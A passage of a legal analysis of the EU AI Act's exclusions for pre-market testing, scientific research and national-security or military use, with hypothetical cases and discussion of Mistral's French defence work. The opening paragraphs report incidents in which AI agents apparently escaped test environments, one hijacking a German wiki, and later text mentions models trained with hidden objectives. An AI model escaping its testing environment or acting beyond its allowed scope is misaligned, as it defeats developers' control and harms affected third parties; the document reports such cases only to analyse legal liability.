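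Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, saying that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

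The wording favours Scannell, because a model reaches the market, and a system goes into service, only when someone supplies it. A developer whose model escapes has not chosen to supply anything. An escape doesn't fit the definition of real-world testing well either, because the developer intended the test to stay in a controlled environment. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He also asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent the escape.

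The Commission has a better case if the escaped agent runs on a model already on the market, because its provider already has duties. That may not help the Commission with the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model is placed on the market, and that OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible.

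The AI Office could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Faisal. Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the Office's first requests for information already covered testing, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A public laboratory that tests autonomous agents on a EuroHPC machine therefore shouldn't assume that the Commission would accept Article 2(8) as a defence if an agent escaped.

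### The wording of Article 2(6)

A developer that relies on Article 2(6) must meet several conditions. Pistillo reads "specifically developed" as covering only systems and models built for science from the start. On this reading, a general assistant does not qualify even if the company that trained it later gives it only to its research department. The project plan, the choice of training data and the application for computing time can all help show what the developer intended.

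A laboratory may also build a scientific system on someone else's general-purpose model, such as a tool that uses EuroLLM-22B to extract measurements from astronomy papers. The exclusion covers systems "or" models, so Pistillo suggests that one could qualify without the other. The astronomy tool could then fall outside the Act while the provider of EuroLLM-22B still had obligations for the model.

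The words "and put into service" add a second condition, that the developer must use the system for science as well as build it for science. A climate institute that trained a system for research but then used it to answer questions from the public would fail this condition.

The phrase "put into service" is hard to apply to models because the Act defines putting into service only for systems. Read literally, the exclusion could never cover a model on its own, which would make its reference to models pointless. A court would more likely read the phrase loosely, to mean that the developer puts the model to use.

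Article 2(6) also does not mention placing a model on the market. The Commission could therefore argue that publishing a model is a separate step that the exclusion does not cover. A university could reply that the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) expressly end when a model is placed on the market, whereas Article 2(6) contains no such limit. The university has the better argument, but it would still have to show that the published model had only a scientific purpose.

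"Sole purpose" is the strictest condition. Under Recital 25, an AI system that does not meet the exclusion's conditions remains subject to the Act even when someone uses it for research. A commercial chatbot, for example, is still covered by the Act when a sociologist uses it to sort interview transcripts. A hospital that develops its own model for medical research loses the exclusion if it also uses the model to write discharge letters.

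The exclusion also covers the output of an excluded system or model. For example, if an excluded model predicts the structure of a protein, using that prediction elsewhere in the EU should not by itself make the Act apply. But a new model trained with an excluded model's help probably needs its own exclusion, because Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

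Other laws still apply to excluded research. Recital 25 calls for researchers to follow recognised ethical and professional standards and the rest of EU law, including the rules on copyright and personal data.

### Why Recital 109 cannot widen the exclusion

Recital 109 is more generous than Article 2(6). Under the recital, people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research should not need to comply with the duties for model providers, though it encourages them to do so voluntarily. It omits the article's words "specifically" and "sole", and it covers people who develop "or" use models for research, whereas the article requires both.

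If Recital 109 were binding, a company could train a general-purpose model for sale, give a copy to its scientists and claim that their use was exempt. A university could also claim an exemption for a model it built partly for research and partly for its administration.

Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot depart from the articles of the same law, and he cites seven judgments of the Court of Justice, from 1998 to 2025, in support. Recitals give the legislators' reasons for the binding rules in the articles, so they cannot remove a condition that an article sets.

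A court can still use Recital 109 to interpret an unclear term. For example, the recital refers directly to providers of general-purpose models, which supports the view that Article 2(6) can cover those models. But a court can't use the recital to remove the word "sole" from Article 2(6), because that word is clear.

### The dispute over "scientific research"

The Act does not define scientific research and development. Recital 25 deals with scientific research and product-oriented research separately, and Pistillo concludes from this that only research that is not product-oriented can qualify under Article 2(6).

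He bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency considers conditions controlled when researchers take measures to minimise exposure, such as letting only qualified people handle the substance. Product and process research, by contrast, includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or looking for new applications.

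Pistillo uses this distinction to derive two criteria, the scale of the research and its purpose. His examples of scientific AI research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. He also includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model performs its calculations. OpenAI, for instance, trained small models with most of their weights set to zero to make those calculations easier to follow.

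He puts training methods that fix weaknesses in current AI systems on the product side, along with techniques for using GPUs more efficiently. A university could do either, and a company could study model organisms, so under his approach the type of institution does not determine which side the work falls on.

The broader reading draws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Recital 159 says scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and demonstration, fundamental and applied research, and privately funded research. Pistillo notes that Finck drew parallels between the GDPR and the AI Act in 2025. But he also cites Finck to support his point that the exclusion covers only scientific research, so the comparison does not necessarily imply a broad exclusion.

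Under the GDPR's definition, a publicly funded consortium or a company's laboratory would be doing scientific research if it built a demonstration model to test a new multilingual training method. The words "and development" in Article 2(6) support this reading, since development usually means more than finding things out. The EU's treaties also commit it to strengthening its scientific and technological bases and promoting research.

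Both analogies are imperfect because Article 2(6) removes a system or model from the AI Act entirely, while REACH exempts scientific research from only some of its requirements and the GDPR relaxes some rules for researchers but still requires safeguards. A broad definition therefore has much larger consequences under the AI Act. EU courts also usually interpret exceptions narrowly.

Scale is the least convincing criterion in the REACH analogy. The AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and its compute thresholds do not separate science from product development. Pistillo himself gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of very large-scale science. A public laboratory that used the whole of JUPITER for two weeks could also be doing only science.

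His criterion of purpose is more useful, though Recital 25 supports it only indirectly. The recital mentions product-oriented research when it describes work *on* AI before release, which is the subject of Article 2(8). Article 2(6) also covers systems that scientists use as tools, such as a model that helps chemists design a catalyst, and it isn't obvious that the contrast with product-oriented research applies to the chemists' work in the same way. Still, the recital uses "scientific research and development" both for the Article 2(6) exclusion and for work on AI, which is some reason to give the phrase the same meaning in both places.

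The most defensible position combines parts of both readings. As under the GDPR, private funding and practical usefulness should not disqualify research. But if the developer aims to improve a model or service that it plans to offer, the work is product development, even if scientists do it and publish the results. This test will be hard to apply when a laboratory does not know in advance whether its findings will end up in a product.

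The European Commission acknowledged in its plans for 2026 that stakeholders had asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, but it does not appear to have published guidelines devoted to them by early December 2026. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models help only indirectly, because their 10^23 criterion is high enough to leave out many small research models.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a sole purpose

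The exclusion requires a model to be made only for scientific research. A general-purpose model seems a poor fit because it can also summarise a court judgment, write software and plan a holiday.

The best reply is that a model's abilities are different from its purpose. A laboratory can buy an ordinary computer and use it only for experiments, even though the computer could also run payroll software. Similarly, linguists might train a broadly capable model to study how languages influence one another during training, because the experiment wouldn't work with a narrower one.

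The structure of the Act supports this reply. The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models but none on providers of narrow models as such, so the reference to models in Article 2(6) would have almost no effect if it could never cover a general-purpose model. Recital 109 also shows that the legislators expected some people to develop general-purpose models for research.

Generality alone should therefore not disqualify a model from the exclusion, but it makes the developer's evidence more important, because a broadly capable model can easily be put to uses other than research. A laboratory with a speech-analysis model can show that the model does little else. If the model is a large language model, the laboratory has to show what people actually do with it, for example through access rules and records of use.

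### Publication, licences and reuse by others

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to use gives up most of that control. Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2023, before the Act was final, that the research exemption arguably ends on public release, because science is probably not the sole purpose of a release. Pistillo quotes their argument to support his narrow reading.

Their argument is convincing when the licence allows any use. A university that lets companies build products on its model has accepted purposes other than research, even if its motive was scientific. The REACH comparison also supports this, since a developer can't keep conditions controlled once anyone can download the weights.

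A university could reply that open publication is part of science, because other researchers need the weights to check its results. This is a good reason to publish the weights, but not to permit commercial use, because a narrower licence could still let other scientists reproduce the work.

A research-only licence therefore makes it more plausible that the exclusion applies. The university's case would be stronger if it approved each applicant, asked for a description of the project and withdrew access from people who broke the terms. A licence on a public download page is weaker evidence, particularly if the university knows that many users ignore it.

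The licence also has to limit use to scientific research, and a ban on commercial use does not do this. A non-commercial licence, like the one available to winners of the earlier EuroHPC competition for start-ups, might allow a charity to use the model as a helpline assistant, which is free but not scientific. A company may do research under a research-only licence, but the licence should not let it develop a product with the model.

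A research-only licence doesn't change why the university built the model. If the university trained it as a general office assistant and added the licence shortly before release, the model would still not be "specifically developed" for science. Without the exclusion in Article 2(6), the licence would also disqualify the model from the lighter open-source duties.

A company that builds a commercial product with a model published for research can't use the model's research purpose to exclude the product from the Act, because the product is a separate AI system with its own purpose. The company might also become the provider of the model if it modifies the model heavily.

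Whether the university keeps the exclusion depends on its own part in the reuse. If the company broke a research-only licence, the university could reasonably argue that it had built and supplied the model only for science and that the company's misuse did not change this. If the university sold the company a commercial licence, it would itself have added a commercial purpose, and it should lose the exclusion from that point, if not earlier.

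If the university kept its exclusion and the company used the model without modifying it, nobody would clearly be responsible for the model's documentation. The Commission might resolve this by treating the company as the provider, as it already does when the original developer has ruled out the EU market.

### Models built for one science

Many scientific models, like the weather model in the Commission's guidelines, are too narrow to be general-purpose, so they fall outside the rules for general-purpose models even without Article 2(6). *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists a model that plays chess or video games among the Commission's other examples. Pistillo describes another scientific model, which Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute developed to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

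The AI Act imposes no model-level duties on the developers of these models, whether or not they publish them. If someone builds one into an AI system, the Act's rules for systems may still apply. A flood-warning service, for example, would need its own assessment even if it used a university's weather model.

A language model trained mainly on chemistry papers is harder to classify. It generates text, its training may have taken more than 10^23 operations, and it can perhaps write code or answer general questions. If it is general-purpose, its developers will have to rely on Article 2(6), and their focus on one science will help show that research is the model's sole purpose.

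The purpose may change if a pharmaceutical company uses such a model to look for a drug it can sell. The exclusion could cover this under the GDPR's approach, which treats it as applied and privately funded research, but it looks like product development under the REACH approach. The company could argue that its product is the drug, not the model, and that Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research on AI. This is reasonable, but a cautious company wouldn't rely on it without guidance from the Commission.

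### Models that automate AI research

The choice between the two readings matters most for models that help develop other models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. A developer could describe everything such a system does as research and claim that the whole system falls outside the Act.

Pistillo would exclude a model used internally only if its work were not product-oriented. A model that searches for better ways to train its developer's next commercial model would therefore still be covered, if the Act applied to its internal use at all. Andrš warned companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house, and considered whether the Act covers such models especially important for AI that builds new versions of itself.

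The Act's treatment of risk supports reading the exclusion narrowly for models used in AI research. Recital 110 mentions risks from models that train other models, and the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It would be odd if using a model in these ways were enough to exclude it from the Act.

Automating research does not by itself make it commercial. A public institute might use a model to run thousands of small experiments on why neural networks learn some skills suddenly, and publish the results without developing a product. The model could qualify for the exclusion if the institute built and used it only for that research.

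The hardest case is a general discovery that somebody later uses in a product. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that invents and tests a new training method, which a company then adopts for its next generation of models. If the company ran the system for that purpose, the work was product-oriented. If an independent university made the discovery and the company read about it in a journal, the later use shouldn't change the university's purpose. If the company funded the university's project, the contract and the rights it gives the company would be important evidence of the project's purpose.

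### Cases A, B and D

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) protected the universities in Case A while they were training their 30-billion-parameter model. After publication, they need Article 2(6) only if the release was commercial. If it was not, they did not place the model on the market and so have no duties as model providers.

The research exclusion adds very little in Case A, because the facts that would make the release commercial also make it hard for the universities to show that the model's sole purpose was scientific. Anyone can download the model, and a company can build a product on it.

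The exclusion could help a little more if the universities changed their terms to supply a new version every year, but only to approved researchers. The regular supply might make this a commercial activity under the Commission's approach, while the restricted access could still support the claim that the model's sole purpose is scientific.

The start-up in Case B can't use Article 2(6), because it developed the model as a product. It can rely on the pre-market exclusion for most of its development work, but that exclusion ends when it publishes the weights. It should also notify the Commission when it learns that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, without waiting for the release.

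The laboratory in Case D has the strongest claim to the exclusion. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) should be enough as long as its researchers only run experiments on the model and have not put it into service as part of a system. Article 2(6) matters if they turn the model into the coding assistant.

Suppose the laboratory trained the model to study how very large models learn, and the assistant only writes code for those experiments. The exclusion could then apply to both, because both serve the same research. If the finance department also used the assistant to prepare contracts, scientific research would no longer be the sole purpose, and the exclusion would not apply. It would also not apply if the laboratory used the assistant to develop a model that it planned to offer to businesses.

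The model's size does not rule out the research exclusion. Article 2(6) contains no compute limit, and the word "always" in Recital 97 cannot add one. The Commission could use the REACH analogy to argue that a training run of more than 10^25 operations is far beyond laboratory scale, but the Large Hadron Collider is a good counterexample because it is scientific research on a very large scale.

The laboratory would still be taking a risk if it stayed silent, because the Commission has not explained how it reads the exclusion and the provider bears the burden of rebutting the systemic-risk presumption. It could tell the Commission about the training run and explain why it considers the model excluded. It should also restrict the assistant to named research projects and keep a record of how people use it.

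## The exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes

A defence ministry can rarely claim that it built a model solely for science, so the ministry in Case C would try to rely on Article 2(3) instead. However, the specific exclusions in Article 2(3) mention only AI systems, and the ministry has a model.

### What Article 2(3) covers

Article 2(3) begins with a general reservation that does not mention systems or models. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it must not "in any event" affect the member states' competences concerning national security. This holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with national security tasks, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also rely on the reservation.

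The next sentence excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, with or without modification. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this exclusion as depending on the system's purpose or use, regardless of who operates it.

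The last sentence of Article 2(3) deals with systems that operate outside the EU. If a European army receives satellite-image analysis from a system in the United States and uses the analysis exclusively for military purposes, the Act does not apply to that system. Without this sentence, the Act could cover the American operator, because it generally applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

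The phrases "in so far" and "exclusively" seem to conflict. "In so far" suggests that the Act can cover a system for some uses but not others, while "exclusively" suggests that a single civilian use ends the exclusion. Recital 24 reconciles them by treating the supplier and the user separately. A supplier that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army that uses the same system for military purposes does not have to.

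The recital also gives the legislators' reasons for the exclusion. It describes national security as the sole responsibility of the member states, with its own operational needs and national rules. For military and defence purposes, it calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI involved in the use of lethal force. This second reason applies much more clearly to an armed drone than to a language model that drafts logistics reports, although the exclusion can cover both.

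### How governments widened the exclusion

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The argument about international law appeared in a compromise text from Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quoted that text in an early critique and pointed out that the EU's treaties refer to "military" and "defence" matters separately, which suggests that the two can differ.

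By December 2022, the exclusion in the Council's negotiating position covered military, defence and national-security activities, whether public or private bodies carried them out, and no longer contained the word "exclusively". The final Act restored that word but otherwise gave governments most of what they wanted. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) concludes that the Act clearly followed the Council's position, which aimed to protect the EU's strategic autonomy and the member states' competence.

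Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) traces the exclusion's wording to similar wording in the Council's 2021 position on a proposed ePrivacy Regulation that the EU never adopted. The member states were responding to 2020 judgments in which the Court of Justice had limited their use of national security as a reason to avoid EU law.

ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the final exclusion. Critics feared that governments would invoke national security to use intrusive AI in areas such as border management. The member states have no common definition of national security, which adds to that concern. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent, because governments had invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

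*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports a disagreement over whether military AI has any effective rules. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi said the priority should be prohibitions and safeguards for military and security uses themselves. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which are mandatory in practice. Such standards can show that a system works reliably, but they don't necessarily protect the people it monitors.

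### The missing reference to models

The Council drafted the specific exclusions in Article 2(3) before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, so the omission of models could be an oversight. But the Council's 2022 versions of the research and pre-market exclusions also mentioned only systems, and the legislators later added models to both of those without adding them to Article 2(3).

On a literal reading, therefore, the duties of model providers apply even if soldiers are a model's only users. EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, which supports this reading. The compliance-software company Modulos reads the Act the same way in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. Its summary says that generative AI used exclusively for national security is outside the Act, but that the chapter on general-purpose models still applies to the model's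 provider. A vendor's summary carries little legal weight, though this one follows the text closely.

The literal reading works well for ordinary commercial models. A company that sells a language model to banks has to document it anyway, and an army buying the same model does not make that documentation more sensitive.

It works much less well for a model that a ministry has trained on secret material. The ministry might have to publish a summary of the training content, which could reveal what kinds of intelligence it collects. If the training run exceeded 10^25 operations, the ministry would also have to notify the Commission about a model whose very existence it might want to keep secret.

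The ministry could respond by citing the general reservation, which isn't limited to systems. The reservation reflects Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect essential state functions and leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty ranks above the Act, so the ministry could make this argument even if Article 2(3) did not exist.

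The general reservation is harder to use than the specific exclusions. It mentions national security but not military or defence purposes as such. A model that schedules maintenance at barracks, for example, has a weaker connection to national security than one that detects incoming missiles. The reservation also protects the member states' competences, so a ministry would have to explain how a duty under the Act would interfere with them.

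Whether the exclusion applies may therefore differ from one duty to another. A ministry could probably adopt a copyright policy without harming national security, but it would have a strong objection to publishing a description of its intelligence archives. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union supports this approach. It allows a member state to withhold information if the state considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, but it does not require setting aside the rest of the law.

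A ministry that builds a model only for itself can also argue that using the model in an exclusively military system does not bring the model under the Act. Under Recital 97, a provider that uses its model in its own system may be placing the model on the market. But the Act does not apply to exclusively military systems, so it would be odd for such a system to be the reason for regulating the model inside it.

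This argument doesn't help a contractor that supplies a finished model to the ministry, because delivering a model to a single customer can place it on the market. The missing reference to models matters most here, because it leaves the contractor with no specific exclusion and only the general reservation to rely on.

### How the Court of Justice treats national-security claims

The Court has not yet ruled on Article 2(3). Its judgments on other EU laws show how it might assess a government's claim that a model falls outside the Act for national security reasons.

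*Privacy International*, decided in October 2020, concerned a British law that let the authorities require telecoms companies to give the security and intelligence agencies bulk data on people's communications and locations. The UK argued that this was a matter of national security and outside EU law. The Court disagreed because the law required companies to process data, which the EU's ePrivacy Directive regulated. It held that EU law did not allow such general and indiscriminate transmission.

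The Court accepted that member states define their own essential security interests. But it held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. The European Commission quotes that holding in its guidelines on the AI Act.

On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain their customers' data. It again applied EU law, but gave governments more discretion. A state can order general retention for a limited period if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order.

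*La Quadrature du Net* also contains the definition of national security that the Commission now uses for the AI Act. The definition covers protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. According to the Commission, later judgments show that it does not include road safety or the administration of justice.

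In *B.K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), a former Slovenian non-commissioned officer who had spent seven days a month on guard duty sought overtime pay for his standby hours. The Court held that Article 4(2) did not exclude all military personnel from the EU's Working Time Directive, and it examined what the soldier was doing.

For example, the directive does not apply to guard duty during initial training, operational training or actual military operations, but it can apply to routine guard duty in peacetime. France, which intervened in the case, had argued for a much broader exemption.

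*Privacy International* suggests that a ministry relying on the general reservation can't exclude a model from the Act just by labelling it "national security". *B.K.* supports examining the particular activity, so a ministry's payroll assistant might fall within the Act even if its targeting model did not. Neither case directly settles how Article 2(3) works, because the Court was interpreting laws with different exceptions.

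The role of private companies is more disputed. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court distinguished between measures a state carries out itself and those that impose duties on companies. Vogiatzoglou argues in a Verfassungsblog article that Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, because it excludes systems regardless of who operates them, and that it arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act.

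That objection seems too strong as applied to the Act's specific exclusions. The Court's judgments limit a state's ability to escape an EU law that would otherwise apply, but they do not clearly require the EU to regulate every military contractor. The legislators expressly chose a broad exclusion for systems, and a court would probably respect that choice.

The Act makes no such express choice for models, so the Court's distinction has more force. The provider of a general-purpose model is often a company that also serves civilian customers. It would struggle to argue that ordinary documentation duties interfere with national security just because one of its customers is an army. A ministry that trains a secret model itself is closer to the purely governmental activity that the Court left to member states.

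Other laws may apply even when the AI Act does not. If an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that a private company collected, EU data-protection law can still apply to the company's processing of that data. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, so a person harmed by a security agency's AI may have a claim under it.

### Models with both military and civilian uses

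Many general-purpose models are useful to both armies and civilians. The table separates the rules for the system from the rules for the model, assuming the literal reading of Article 2(3) is correct.

| Situation | AI system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| An army buys a civilian model | The Act does not cover exclusively military use | The provider keeps its existing duties |
| A ministry releases a defence model to civilians | The Act covers civilian use from the start | Duties apply once the model reaches the market |
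| A contractor sells the same product to armies and companies | The contractor must comply | The model's provider must comply |
| Police use a model in criminal investigations | The Act covers the system | The provider keeps its duties |

An army that buys a civilian model does not bring its own operations under the Act. Recital 24 protects the army's ability to use a system that the Act covers because it is sold for civilian purposes. But the model's provider still has to comply with the Act, which can affect what the army is able to buy.

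*Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the AI company Primer, warns that rules for general-purpose models could limit the tools available to armed forces. For example, if a provider kept a model out of Europe because of the Act, European armed forces might lose access to it. They could still negotiate a separate military supply, but would lose some of the advantages of buying a mass-market product.

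Releasing a defence model to civilians is harder. A ministry might train a model to translate intercepted messages and later offer it to hospitals. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, is responsible for its compliance. The Act would also cover the model once it reached the market, even though most of its development took place in secret.

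The ministry would then have to describe training data that it had never expected to disclose. Besliu reports Ajanovic's objection that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can't fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built into the system. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that such systems may not meet EU standards when civilians start using them. A ministry could reduce this problem by keeping records from the start, or by training a separate civilian model without the classified data.

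A contractor that serves both civilian and military customers can sell the same system to both if the system complies with the Act. It needs a separate military version only if the Act's requirements get in the way of what the army wants. Vogiatzoglou writes in a Verfassungsblog article that such a contractor will need to develop at least two types of system, one that complies and one that does not, but Recital 24 does not require this.

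A company might use the same model to build a drone-control system that it sells only to armies and a warehouse-control system that it sells only to retailers. The drone system would be outside the Act. If the company had placed the model on the market, it would still have duties for the model, just as it would if it sold only the warehouse system.

The national-security exclusion does not automatically cover police work. The European Commission states that the Act covers AI systems used for law enforcement, such as investigating burglaries or predicting where they will happen. The same applies to systems used by the EU's own security agencies, including Europol and Frontex. A company that offers facial recognition for both policing and national security must comply with the Act, although an intelligence agency's use of that product remains excluded.

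Counter-terrorism work can fall inside or outside the exclusion. A domestic intelligence service might use a language model to search intercepted messages for a planned attack, while the police might use the same model to prepare a prosecution after an arrest. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has both intelligence tasks and criminal-police powers, so whether the exclusion applies can't be determined from the user's identity alone. The Court distinguishes a serious threat to national security from the general and permanent risk of crime or unrest, but this distinction is difficult to apply when a provider has to classify its product before anyone has used it.

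### Mistral's work for the French armed forces

Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models, shows how these rules could apply. It signed a cooperation agreement with the French defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, in March 2025. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025) describes joint research on robotics, automation and models embedded in equipment, as well as work to turn some of Mistral's technology into French defence products.

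A broader framework agreement followed. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that it runs for three years and that the ministry notified Mistral of the award on 16 December 2025. The agreement gives access to Mistral's models, software and services to the armed forces and to public bodies linked to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service.

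According to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026), Mistral said that its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defence data. The announcement did not name the machines. One possibility is Asgard, a classified supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, near Paris, which the armed forces ministry ordered from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange for the armed forces and defence companies (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, 2024).

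The ministry planned to keep Asgard disconnected from the internet and have security-cleared French citizens maintain it. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes it as a machine for training and running models that cannot leave a secure environment. Asgard is therefore suitable for Mistral's defence work, but this does not show that Mistral's models run on it.

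Asgard is not a EuroHPC machine, but Mistral has used EuroHPC compute before. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo for their resources and help in its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, an early model that it released openly. None of this affects whether the security exclusion applies.

Mistral could not argue that its main models exist exclusively for defence. Defence brings in 10% to 15% of its revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), and its customers include the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) covers a trial of Mistral Medium across civilian ministries. Mistral therefore has the ordinary duties of a model provider for the models it markets in the EU, regardless of how the French army uses them.

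Further training by the same provider usually counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A version that Mistral fine-tunes on military records might therefore legally count as part of a commercial model that the company must document for the AI Office. The general reservation should protect the classified details, but it would not remove Mistral's duties for the commercial model.

If AMIAD did the fine-tuning independently, it would probably not become a provider unless its changes passed the one-third compute threshold. The same work would therefore be treated differently depending on who did it, which gives a ministry that wants to keep its changes out of Mistral's documentation a reason to train on its own machines with its own staff.

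The framework agreement also covers uses that may not be exclusively military. ONERA does civil aerospace research as well as defence work, and the hydrographic service produces charts for civilian sailors. If either used a Mistral-based system for a civilian task, that use would fall within the Act, even though a defence ministry had paid for the system. The Act might impose few obligations in practice, because its main burdens are on high-risk systems.

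France has since made it easier to buy AI for military use by designating defence AI as an essential security interest, which allows the government to use exceptional procurement procedures (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). The government defined defence AI as AI in systems that enable or prevent the use of force.

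That definition is narrower than the exclusion in Article 2(3), because a system that translates intelligence reports can have a national-security purpose without being part of a weapon. The designation also concerns procurement, so it doesn't determine whether the AI Act applies. France could cite the designation as evidence of how seriously it regards a project, but under *Privacy International* that would not be enough by itself to exclude the project from the Act.

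### Case C in two versions

Suppose first that the ministry in Case C keeps the model for itself and uses it only to plan military operations. The specific exclusion covers its planning system, even if the system selects people for military surveillance. The ministry can argue that the model never reached the market, and can rely on the general reservation if the Commission disagrees. The Act's model duties are therefore unlikely to apply.

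The result is less certain if a contractor develops the model under its own name, because delivering it to the ministry could count as placing it on the market. The contractor could invoke the general reservation because the ministry entrusted it with a national-security task. It would have a good argument against having to publish secret information, but a weaker one against having to keep documentation that stays with the ministry.

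The ministry could also lose its protection through everyday use. The French ministry planned to give all its staff access to GenIAl, a chatbot it described as a defence equivalent of ChatGPT. If the ministry in Case C built a similar chatbot on its model and let managers use it to rank civilian job applicants, the recruitment system would have a purpose outside the exclusion. The model might then also count as placed on the market under Recital 97. The ministry should keep such tools separate from its military systems, preferably by using another model for them.

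In the other version, the ministry offers the model to other agencies or to companies. Whether the exclusion still applies depends more on how they use the model than on how many of them there are. Sharing it with the foreign intelligence service would not necessarily end the exclusion, since that agency could use it exclusively for national security. An arms manufacturer could also use it only for a defence contract.

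If the ministry offers the model to the police, a civilian ministry or an airline, it can no longer describe the model's purpose as exclusively military. Any system these organisations build on the model needs its own assessment. Supplying the model to companies would also make it much harder to argue that it had not reached the market, especially if the ministry charged for access. Passing it to another part of the same state would be less clearly commercial.

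Once the model reached the market, the ministry would normally have the same duties as a company. It could still invoke national security to protect particular information, but not to avoid all those duties for a product it had chosen to offer to civilians.

The ministry may find it simpler to release a smaller model that it trained only on public data. It could document this model fully and keep the original for military use. A renamed copy of the original would not work, because it would contain whatever the original had learned from classified data.

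### Who decides, and who can check

The organisation that develops or uses the AI is the first to decide whether the security exclusion applies. The Act does not require a ministry to apply for the exclusion or obtain a certificate. A provider that considers its product exclusively military can therefore stay silent, and the Commission may never learn that the product exists.

The Commission or a national authority can disagree if it finds out. A case could reach the Court of Justice if a provider challenged a fine or a national court asked for guidance. The Commission could also bring proceedings against the member state. If it believed a state was misusing its right to withhold security information, it could go directly to the Court under Article 348 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Court would rule in private.

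A case would still need evidence, and the ministry would hold most of it. Contracts, access records and the list of organisations using a model could show whether its purpose was exclusively military, but a government may classify all of them. Civilian use is easier to detect, because someone outside the security services will usually see a product, a public contract or a decision made using the system.

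Military AI may be subject to unpublished national rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey and noted that governments often regulate it this way. If a country has published no rules for its defence models, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has unpublished ones or none.

Besliu found that no single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI from European Defence Fund projects once they end. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund's role stops at research and development. The fund is paying €18 million for FaRADAI, which develops AI for military environments with little data, and €13.5 million for EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks.

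Gambula told Besliu that the EU could not adopt the central oversight of the US Department of Defense, because EU member states remain sovereign in this area. They can agree on common technical standards, but each decides whether to use them. For a model that never leaves a ministry, meaningful checks are therefore most likely to come from national courts, parliament or auditors, if they have the necessary security clearance.

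## How the AI Office would supervise a publicly funded or publicly trained model

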